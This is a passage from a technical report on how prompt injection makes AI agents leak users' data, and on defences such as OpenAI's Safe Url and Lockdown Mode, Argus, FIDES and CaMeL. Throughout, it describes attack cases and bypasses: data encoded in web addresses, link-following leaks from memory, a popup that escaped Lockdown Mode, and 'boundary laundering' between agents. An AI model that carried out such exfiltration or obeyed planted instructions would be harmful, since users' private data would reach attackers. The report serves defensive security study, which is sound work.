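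This blocks the method used in ShadowLeak and the Rovo leak. An attacker can still supply a complete address, but has to write it before learning anything about the victim, so the address can't contain the salary. If Claude opens it, the attacker does learn that somebody's assistant read the page.

The software therefore has to decide which addresses count as supplied. The developer version accepted any address that had appeared in the user's messages, the results of certain tools, or earlier search and fetch results. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the user's messages can include text the user didn't write. Many applications paste an email or document into the same message as the user's request, so an address written by a stranger counts as supplied by the user. The rule against composing new addresses still applies in that case, and Willison thought this rule gave the most protection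 against common attacks.

In July 2026 a gap in the rule led to a leak from Claude's ordinary chat product. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) explains that Claude could open links it found on pages it had already fetched, much as people do when they browse. Whoever writes a page chooses its links, so an outsider could decide which addresses Claude was allowed to open next. Each choice among permitted addresses can reveal a little about whatever the choice depends on, and the rule did not limit how many choices Claude made.

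Claude's memory gave the attacker personal data to steal. The chat product keeps a summary of what it has learned about the user and adds it to every conversation, and it can also search past chats. In Paul's test, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer to a website during a conversation that looked innocuous. As with ShadowLeak, the model's caution delayed the leak but didn't prevent it. Claude resisted the more obvious instructions, and Paul tried several pretexts before finding one that worked.

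Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links inside the pages it has fetched, according to Willison (2026). The company did not pay Paul a reward, saying its staff had already found the problem. Its documentation had warned developers of a "residual risk" even with the rule in place. It had advised developers worried about leaks to switch the tool off, cap the number of requests or restrict the domains, but few people using the chat product would have read that advice.

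The fix makes Claude somewhat less convenient to use. If a page about a new law links to the law's text, Claude can no longer open the link directly. It has to find the text through a search, or the user has to paste in the address. Some data could still leak in principle, because Claude chooses which search results to open, but an outsider has much less control over those results than over the links on their own page.

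### OpenAI's check that an address is already public

Anthropic's rule depends on where an address appeared in the conversation, whereas OpenAI wanted evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI argued in January 2026 that an address already known on the public web, independently of any user's chats, is much less likely to contain that user's private data.

To apply this, OpenAI maintains an index of public web addresses found by a crawler, a program that explores the web much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address with someone's salary added to it should not be in the index. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the request goes ahead. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user and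 waits for a decision.

The match has to be exact, because even one added word could be private. Suppose the index contains the address of a news article, and planted text gets ChatGPT to add the title of a confidential email to the end of it. A domain allowlist would let the request through because the site is the same, but the changed address is not in the index. The check doesn't have to work out whether the added text is private, so a secret that the model has encoded also fails to match.

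OpenAI claims only one guarantee for this design, that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address it fetches. A user who accepts the warning can still send the data. OpenAI does not promise that a page is truthful, that it contains no hostile instructions or that it won't mislead the user. ChatGPT could repeat a false bank account number from a public page without breaking the guarantee.

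In Embrace The Red, Rehberger, who reported the original image leak to OpenAI in 2023 and later got past the company's first fix, calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. It stopped the bypasses he had shown in public. Small leaks remain possible because an agent that may open many public addresses still reveals some information through which ones it opens. OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper on the check. Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session, so that repeated requests reveal less.

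His larger worry is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature. This happened with OpenAI's earlier image check, which was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps. OpenAI says the current check, Safe Url, covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in the Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs for the user have a separate safeguard, which isolates them and asks for consent if they try to communicate unexpectedly.

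Rehberger dates the stronger check to around August 2025, the month OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without explaining how. ShadowLeak made Deep Research open an address containing an employee's details, which the check is designed to prevent. The timing suggests that the check was at least part of the fix, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Users also get warnings about legitimate addresses that the crawler has never seen. A page published this morning may not be in the index yet, and a delivery-tracking link that a shop has made for one customer wouldn't be in it. The warning about the tracking link is correct, because the address does contain something personal. The software can't distinguish a user's own tracking link from a leak, so it has to leave the decision to the user.

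### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for users who can do without the live web. It first offered the mode to organisations on its business, education and healthcare plans, then extended it to personal accounts and smaller businesses on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for a small group of people at higher risk, such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations.

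Lockdown Mode removes most of the features that make requests, whereas the earlier designs decide which requests are safe. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live request outside the company's network. This prevents the small leak that remains under both Claude's rule and the public-address check, because a site's owner can't learn which page the assistant chose to read. However, search results may be out of date or missing.

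OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists other features that users lose. Deep Research and agent mode are off. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't fetch images from the web or download files to analyse. Users can't approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and programs. They can still upload files, generate images and use ChatGPT's memory.

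Apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as email or file storage, are the main way data can still leak. For personal accounts and small businesses, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically disable every app. Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow, because some employees need apps to do their work.

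OpenAI recommends that administrators not enable actions such as editing a file unless they are confident that no attacker could see the effects. A note that ChatGPT adds to a file could leak private data if an outside contractor can open the file, but not if only the user's team can. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it gives ChatGPT more private data that could leak by another route. An administrator therefore has to judge the enabled apps together, which is harder than approving them one at a time.

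Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so turning it on in ChatGPT doesn't protect confidential files when they are opened in Codex. Developers control Codex's access with separate settings that restrict which domains it can reach and which types of request it can make. Limiting it to requests that only read pages would not be enough to prevent leaks, as ShadowLeak showed.

With the mode on, planted instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file, and they can still spoil an answer. OpenAI doesn't promise that no data will leak, and mentions enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

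One such gap soon turned up in the feature that previews HTML pages. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that crafted content in a preview could get round the restrictions and send out chat data. The security company Check Point found that a pop-up window could escape the isolated area where ChatGPT displays the preview. Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026) reports that an ordinary conversation was enough to trigger this in the desktop app. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point retested the fix before the case became public in early November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* also covered the case.

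Lockdown Mode is still a deterministic defence. Its limits on browsing worked as designed, but they did not cover the route through the preview. The repair closed that route to everyone, whereas a detector that misses one attack in a hundred will keep missing some.

Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, defended the choice as a trade-off worth making for people at elevated risk but not for everyone. They can both be right, because most users would lose more from giving up live browsing than they expect to lose from an attack. But those users may not realise they have accepted the risk.

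### Enforcing limits beneath the agent

A rule built into a web tool applies only to requests made through that tool. An agent that can run commands can start another program that makes its own requests. The usual solution is to run the commands in an isolated environment, but the isolation can also be incomplete. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an unintended path to the public internet from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could have caused ChatGPT to send out a user's messages and uploaded files through this path. OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

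Argus, a system from researchers at Virginia Tech and North Carolina State University, checks an AI agent's requests in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so the kernel receives the same kind of request however an attacker words an instruction and whichever local tool the agent uses to carry it out. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Argus records what the user asked for, then checks the agent's kernel requests against that task. Argus uses fixed rules for the common cases and a slower analysis of meaning for the rest.

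When Argus finds a request that doesn't fit the task, it stops only the program responsible and tells the agent what it blocked. The agent can then plan another way to finish the task. Argus ends the whole session only after the agent has used up a set number of retries.

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark that runs real commands, so they could check what each attack did in the kernel's records. It has 126 attack runs, including password theft and attempts to evade monitoring, and 43 harmless runs. They tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Argus blocked 74.1 percent of attacks on average, with a range of 61.1 to 100 percent depending on the model. The agents kept 96.8 to 98.4 percent of their usefulness on tasks.

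On average, Argus failed to block about one attack in four. The allowlist in the eBay experiment let nothing through, but it only had to block a domain that the researchers had left off it, while Argus had to determine whether a wide range of actions fitted a task described in ordinary language. Argus enforces its decisions reliably, but some of them are guesses, so the defence as a whole is probabilistic. An organisation could combine it with an allowlist, which would block requests to unlisted sites even if Argus allowed them.

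Argus also has to be installed on the Linux machine where the agent runs. It can't monitor what a remote service does after the agent contacts that service. A company could not have used Argus against ShadowLeak, for instance, because the request left from OpenAI's servers.

### Asking the user to confirm

OpenAI's check leaves the decision to the user when it can't verify an address, and many products require the user's approval before an agent sends a message or changes a record. Only the user knows what they wanted. Someone who asked for a summary of the morning's mail can see at once that the task doesn't require sending a salary to an unfamiliar website.

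Asking the user for approval works best if it happens rarely and the user sees exactly what data will be sent and who will receive it. OpenAI says Safe Url can show the user the information it is about to send. With only a question such as "Allow web access?", the user couldn't judge whether the request is safe. Software outside the model also has to ask the question and hold the outbound request until the user answers. Notion AI asked only after the browser had sent the data, and Claude Cowork didn't ask before the file upload.

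Showing the user the address helps less if the model has disguised the data in it, as it did in ShadowLeak. The user may then see only a long string of meaningless characters, and can't recognize the attack from that because many harmless addresses look the same. Refusing the request is safer, but the user may not know this, and refusing may interrupt the task.

An attacker can also give the user a reason to approve a request. Lan and colleagues give the example of presenting it as a connection test, and doubt that most users could tell whether such a test is genuine. They also argue that requiring approval for every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, since the user would have to watch it work.

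Users can also get into the habit of approving warnings without reading them. Suppose an assistant opens 100 addresses a day and its software can't verify five of them. The user would see about 1,250 warnings in a year of 250 working days, and quite possibly none of them would concern an attack. In that case, clicking "yes" without reading would have been right every time, and faster. The user would then have little reason to read the warning for a real attack, which would look the same as the others.

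Users have fewer requests to judge if software settles most cases itself. OpenAI's check lets known public addresses through and warns only about addresses that might contain something private. It can also send the agent to another website without involving the user, much as Argus lets an agent plan again after a block. Trying another site is often better for an ordinary research task, since another page will usually contain the same information. Asking for approval makes more sense for infrequent actions that have no substitute, such as emailing a new recipient or, after Salesforce's repair of SalesBleed, posting in a company's Slack.

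Some vendors leave even more to the user. Anthropic advised people trying Claude Cowork to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" and to avoid giving it access to sensitive local files. PromptArmor agrees with Willison that this is unfair to people who aren't programmers, and notes that Anthropic was also encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops. With a confirmation prompt, users at least know when they have to make a decision, but users told to watch for suspicious actions have to notice an upload in the middle of a long task without being told what a suspicious one looks like.

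Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's setting for its most cautious users, reflects these doubts. Users can normally approve network access for code in Canvas. Lockdown Mode blocks that access without giving them the option, so they can't be tricked into approving it. However, they can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

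## Can a system track where data came from and stop it leaving?

An allowlist treats every request to a permitted site alike, whether the assistant has just read a stranger's email or only its user's question. Taint tracking takes into account what the assistant has read. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by its origin, keeps the labels attached as the assistant works, and checks them before each tool call. A web request allowed at the start of a task can therefore be blocked after the assistant has read an outsider's page. The wider theory, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s.

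### Labels and the rule for combining them

A label records who may read a piece of data (its confidentiality) and whether an outsider could have written or altered it (its integrity). In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. A finer scheme lists the people who may read each item. Data enters through sources, such as a mailbox or a web page, where it gets its label. It leaves, or has some lasting effect, through sinks, which are actions such as sending a message or opening a web address.

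Whatever the assistant produces inherits the strictest labels of everything that went into it. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the only people who may read something made from x and y are

R(x) ∩ R(y)

which means the people who could already read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an assistant to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. If the assistant reads both emails before it writes a reply, the reply's readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send it to Marco without asking. There is no attacker in this example, so the rule also catches ordinary mistakes by the model.

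Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check for a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ as

ℓ(f) ⊑ π(f) and ℓ(aᵢ) ⊑ π(aᵢ) for every i

Here ℓ is the label something carries, π is the strictest label the policy accepts, and ⊑ means "no stricter than". The decision to make the call has its own label, ℓ(f), which covers everything the model had read by then.

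For most tools that send data, Microsoft's researchers let a call through if at least one of two conditions holds:

the context is trusted, or W ⊆ R

where W is the set of people who would see the data and R is the set of people who may read it. In a trusted context no outsider has influenced the decision, so the user presumably wanted to send the data. And if everyone who would see the data may read it anyway, the call gives nothing away, even if an attacker prompted it.

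### A calendar entry and a web request

Suppose Alex asks an assistant to find out when an order will arrive and put the date in Alex's private calendar. Priya has emailed the order number and a confidential price. The email counts as trusted because the mail system has verified that Priya wrote it. The supplier's web page gives the delivery date, but someone has planted instructions in the page to send the price to an outside server.

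| Step | Who would see data sent | Result of the check | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | Nobody | No check needed | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Read Priya's email | Nobody new | Passes | Trusted, only Alex and Priya may read |
| Open the supplier's page | The supplier | Passes, because the context is trusted | Untrusted, only Alex and Priya may read |
| Add the calendar entry | Alex | Passes, because Alex may read the data | Unchanged |
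| Send the web request | The outside server's owner | Fails both conditions | Unchanged |

The planted text could have influenced the last two calls. The calendar entry passes because only Alex can see it, though it may be wrong if the page gave a false date. It would fail if the whole company could read the calendar, or if the entry invited the supplier. The web request fails whatever its address looks like, so encoding the price wouldn't help the attacker. The assistant also used a web request to open the supplier's page, but it hadn't yet read anything an outsider wrote.

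### FIDES

Once the supplier's page is in the context, everything the assistant does afterwards counts as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft to delay this as long as possible. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call. An assistant can therefore forward three emails to a colleague without the model reading them.

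A model has to read the emails to summarise them. FIDES gives this job to a separate, "quarantined" model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. An instruction planted in an email can spoil the summary but can't start a tool call.

Some tasks also require a decision based on the text's content, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The main model can send that question to the quarantined model and have software restrict the answer to yes or no. FIDES adds the answer's type to the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text where it would reject a free-form sentence. A yes or no is only one bit, which is too small to hold an instruction. As a last resort, the main model can read the variable itself, but then the context takes on the variable's label.

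Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, because the model could read a variable's contents and then continue as usual. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was a real hijack.

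The zero result depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. No company will know in advance which attacks it will face, so it has to work out for itself which of its fields a stranger could write to.

The checks also stopped agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o1 completed when not under attack.

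| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| Basic agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 16 percent more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner ran under the same checks. FIDES's completion rate was about 23 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. With GPT-4o the gap was about 34 points, so the protection reduced task completion less with a better model.

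Much of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says, which the policy forbids. In about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right tool calls depended on data the agent first had to read, compared with 10 percent or less of the office and travel tasks. Some failures were mistakes by the model, such as mixing up variable names. Each question to the quarantined model also adds time and computation, which the researchers had not tried to reduce.

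Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. One task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates but not descriptions. It assumed a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

### CaMeL

The quarantined model in FIDES comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed having one model plan and use tools while another, without tools, reads anything untrusted. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and built CaMeL to close it.

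Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model doesn't receive the notes, so editing them can't change its plan. But somebody who edits the notes can make the quarantined model, which reads them, return a different address. The assistant then follows the original plan and sends the document to that address instead of Bob's.

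CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The planning model, which sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a complete program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
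4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and passes these records on to any value derived from it. Before a tool call, a policy function looks at them and allows or denies the call.

Bob's address comes from the notes, so it counts as untrusted. The interpreter can send the document if the user already trusts the address, and can ask the user otherwise.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, because the program is written before any of that text arrives. The text can still influence which of the program's branches runs. FIDES is more flexible, since its model chooses each step after receiving the result of the last and can open a variable if it has to. But CaMeL has a privacy advantage because its planning model never receives the user's mail. A company could rent a powerful model for planning and run a small one on the user's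 computer to read the mail.

A fixed plan can't adapt to unexpected results. The program has to process results its author has never seen, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also saw programs make undetected errors. When a database had no data for the requested dates, a tool sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program used it.

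According to Kolluri and colleagues, the FIDES and CaMeL papers found that these systems reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, which teams of agents worked on. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

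### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several agents work together, even if they all run CaMeL. In their test, a coordinating agent had to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a messaging agent. The coordinator and the database agent correctly treated an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into the message that told the messaging agent what to do. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

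The researchers call this boundary laundering, because the data lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next. Their fix gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data.

The average attack success rate on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the repair. Each of the five models faced 949 attacks. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL crossed between agents in this way. The repair lowered task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points, though by less than one point for the two strongest models. No data-flow policies were active in any of these tests, so the results show that outsiders couldn't change the plan but don't show whether they could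 alter a value such as Bob's address.

GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without CaMeL, so they were not a hard test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a harder one, with attacks adapted to a defence that works outside the model. The adapted attacks had a low success rate of 2.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for fixed attacks, but the experiment was small. CaMeL has not yet been tested in the same way.

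### Coarser versions of the same idea

A developer can get part of this protection without labelling anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
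|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what a planned call sends, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
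| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by reference | Change the value behind a reference, such as Bob's address |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt after turning it into, say, a database query | Act through any untrusted text that remains |

These patterns settle in advance which text may influence which action, so the software has no labels to track while the agent runs. They limit the agent to certain kinds of task, but that is enough for some jobs. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model can check each file. The most an attacker can then do with a malicious file is have it treated as an invoice, which they could also have achieved by sending a real one.

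Meta's Rule of Two is coarser still. It lets an agent work unsupervised with any two of untrusted input, private data and the power to act or communicate, but not all three. This amounts to keeping one label for the whole session. Alex's calendar entry would need approval because the session has all three. Tracking labels for each call lets the entry through and stops only the web request.

Meta allows an agent to change its combination partway through. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it accesses the company's internal systems. This is a manual form of taint tracking, with a single switch from one combination to another.

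### Use in products

In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced in May that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft has also worked with its subsidiary GitHub on an experimental version for Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant. That version covers only some tools so far, and users have to switch it on.

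GitHub's connector for AI agents can now label what it returns. It labels text from public projects as public and untrusted, and text from private projects as private and trusted. In Microsoft's example of an attack, a stranger posts a request on a public project, asking for material from a private one. An agent that has read the request and the private material holds private data in an untrusted context, so the policy stops it from posting anything in public.

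These labels depend on where the text is stored, which isn't always where it came from. In the Cursor case, a stranger's support email became a ticket in the company's own Jira system. If a company copied outside messages into a private GitHub project the same way, the agent would treat them as trusted. To prevent this, the software that copies the messages would have to copy their labels too.

Agent Framework also has a risky default. If a developer forgets to label a tool, its output counts as trusted and public, so the checks let it through. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled output should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would also block more calls in programs where only some tools are labelled.

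### Labels that spread

Labels only get stricter as data combines, so a long task tends to end with everything labelled untrusted and secret. If the email about Alex's order had come from a stranger, for example, the assistant could not have opened the supplier's page. Microsoft acknowledges that in Agent Framework one untrusted item can affect the rest of a run. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that variables reduce the problem but slow agents down. It calls for principled rules on when software may safely relax a label.

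Kolluri and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, try to make the agent take the labels into account when it plans. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model which labels and policies apply. The model must give a justification before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to vouch for the contents, which the researchers call endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a trusted context, an agent that simply reads the email must ask for approval ten times, whereas an agent that asks the user to endorse it can do all ten after one question.

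On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on WASP, another benchmark, but no task there required the agent to base its plan on what it read.

Endorsement relies heavily on a single answer from the user. A user who endorses the visible list of jobs in an email would also endorse any hidden text in it, unless the software shows everything the model will receive.

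Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the usual way of measuring how much these defences hinder an agent. Published comparisons give the protected agent no human help, but treat every action by the unprotected agent as if a person had approved it. Real products often require approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, requires it in the Visual Studio Code editor for any tool that does more than read. Such products should be judged by how many approvals the labels save. On AgentDojo, even a basic form of tracking cut the number by up to a third with no loss of completed tasks. The argument is weaker for people who let their agents act without asking, since every call the policy blocks is a new interruption for them.

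### What a model's own words inherit

Nobody can yet reliably tell which documents affected a sentence that a language model wrote after reading ten of them, although it is easy to tell which inputs affected the result when an ordinary program adds two numbers. FIDES therefore gives the sentence the combined label of everything in the context. Even if the assistant's reply to Marco only set a time for lunch, the software would hold it back, because the model had read Priya's sales figures.

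Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this is often too cautious, and cite a way around it from Siddiqui and colleagues. Software looks for a smaller set of documents that would produce a similar answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without the other documents.

Other systems try to estimate which inputs influenced which outputs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists two from this year: NeuroTaint, which follows taint through both the model and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive arguments. With more precise labels, a system would block fewer harmless calls. But if it relies on a model to judge influence, an attacker may be able to fool that model, and the defence becomes probabilistic again.

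### Who writes the policies, and who may release data

CaMeL's designers list the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation of their system. Willison is uneasy about any scheme that makes ordinary users think about security policies, because he still finds them hard to get right after two decades of work on application security.

The experiments suggest that a few policies can cover many tools. Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three. Microsoft wants toolmakers to supply labels and policies with their tools so that users don't have to write any. It has published a gateway that adds labels and policies to tools that lack them, but someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it and choose a policy.

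Some rules apply to a whole task rather than a single call. For example, a company's security team may require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes an extension that checks the program before running it. The extension maps every path the program could take, then uses standard verification software to look for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. A language model can also translate rules from plain English into logic, but if it mistranslates one, the software will enforce the wrong rule.

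Users sometimes want to share private data, and a system that never let them would be useless for email. The "trusted context" condition allows this by assuming that the agent is doing what the user asked. The condition rules out interference by an attacker, but the agent can still leak data by mistake. For example, when Alex's assistant opened the supplier's page, it could have accidentally put the confidential price in the web address, and the check would have allowed it.

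Prudentia has no general way to mark data as safe to release. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether data is safe to release depends too much on the situation, so their system prompts the user about each call. Labels make such prompts more informative. Microsoft's can name the people who would see the data for the first time, which gives the user much more information than a request to allow a message.

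A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers drawn from private documents should also count them, because enough single bits add up to a secret.

### Leaks that the labels don't cover

FIDES checks what to block just before a tool call, and treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. EchoLeak and the other image leaks sent data out through that answer. Costa and colleagues note that software can run the check earlier to cover answers too, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unlisted servers as public sinks. With those changes, FIDES would block an EchoLeak image for the same reason it blocks Alex's web request. A developer who adopts FIDES without them would leave open the most common leak route in this report.

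The labels also depend on the user's request coming from the user. SearchLeak replaced the request with an attacker's words, which would have carried the trusted label from the start.

Data can also leak through covert channels. A user might ask an assistant to check their mail for a hospital appointment and, if there is one, to open the hospital's parking page. The page's address contains nothing from the email, but anyone who sees the request learns that the user has an appointment. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly from a source to a sink, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of calls, their timing or the size of its network traffic.

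A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would also prevent leaks through an agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues rejected it because an agent could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders once it had read anything private. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for phones, also use a weaker guarantee. This seems reasonable for an assistant that handles ordinary office mail, since such leaks are usually small, but it is harder to accept when the secret is a single fact, such as the existence of a merger.

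CaMeL has similar gaps, some of them in its code rather than its design. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two that Garby and colleagues found this year. First, the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when it depends on an untrusted condition, for example when that condition made the program skip a step that would have changed the value. Second, when a policy blocks a call, CaMeL may try again, so an observer can learn a little about the hidden data from each failure. The version for teams of agents doesn't retry, so it avoids the second problem, but it uses the same interpreter and still has the first.
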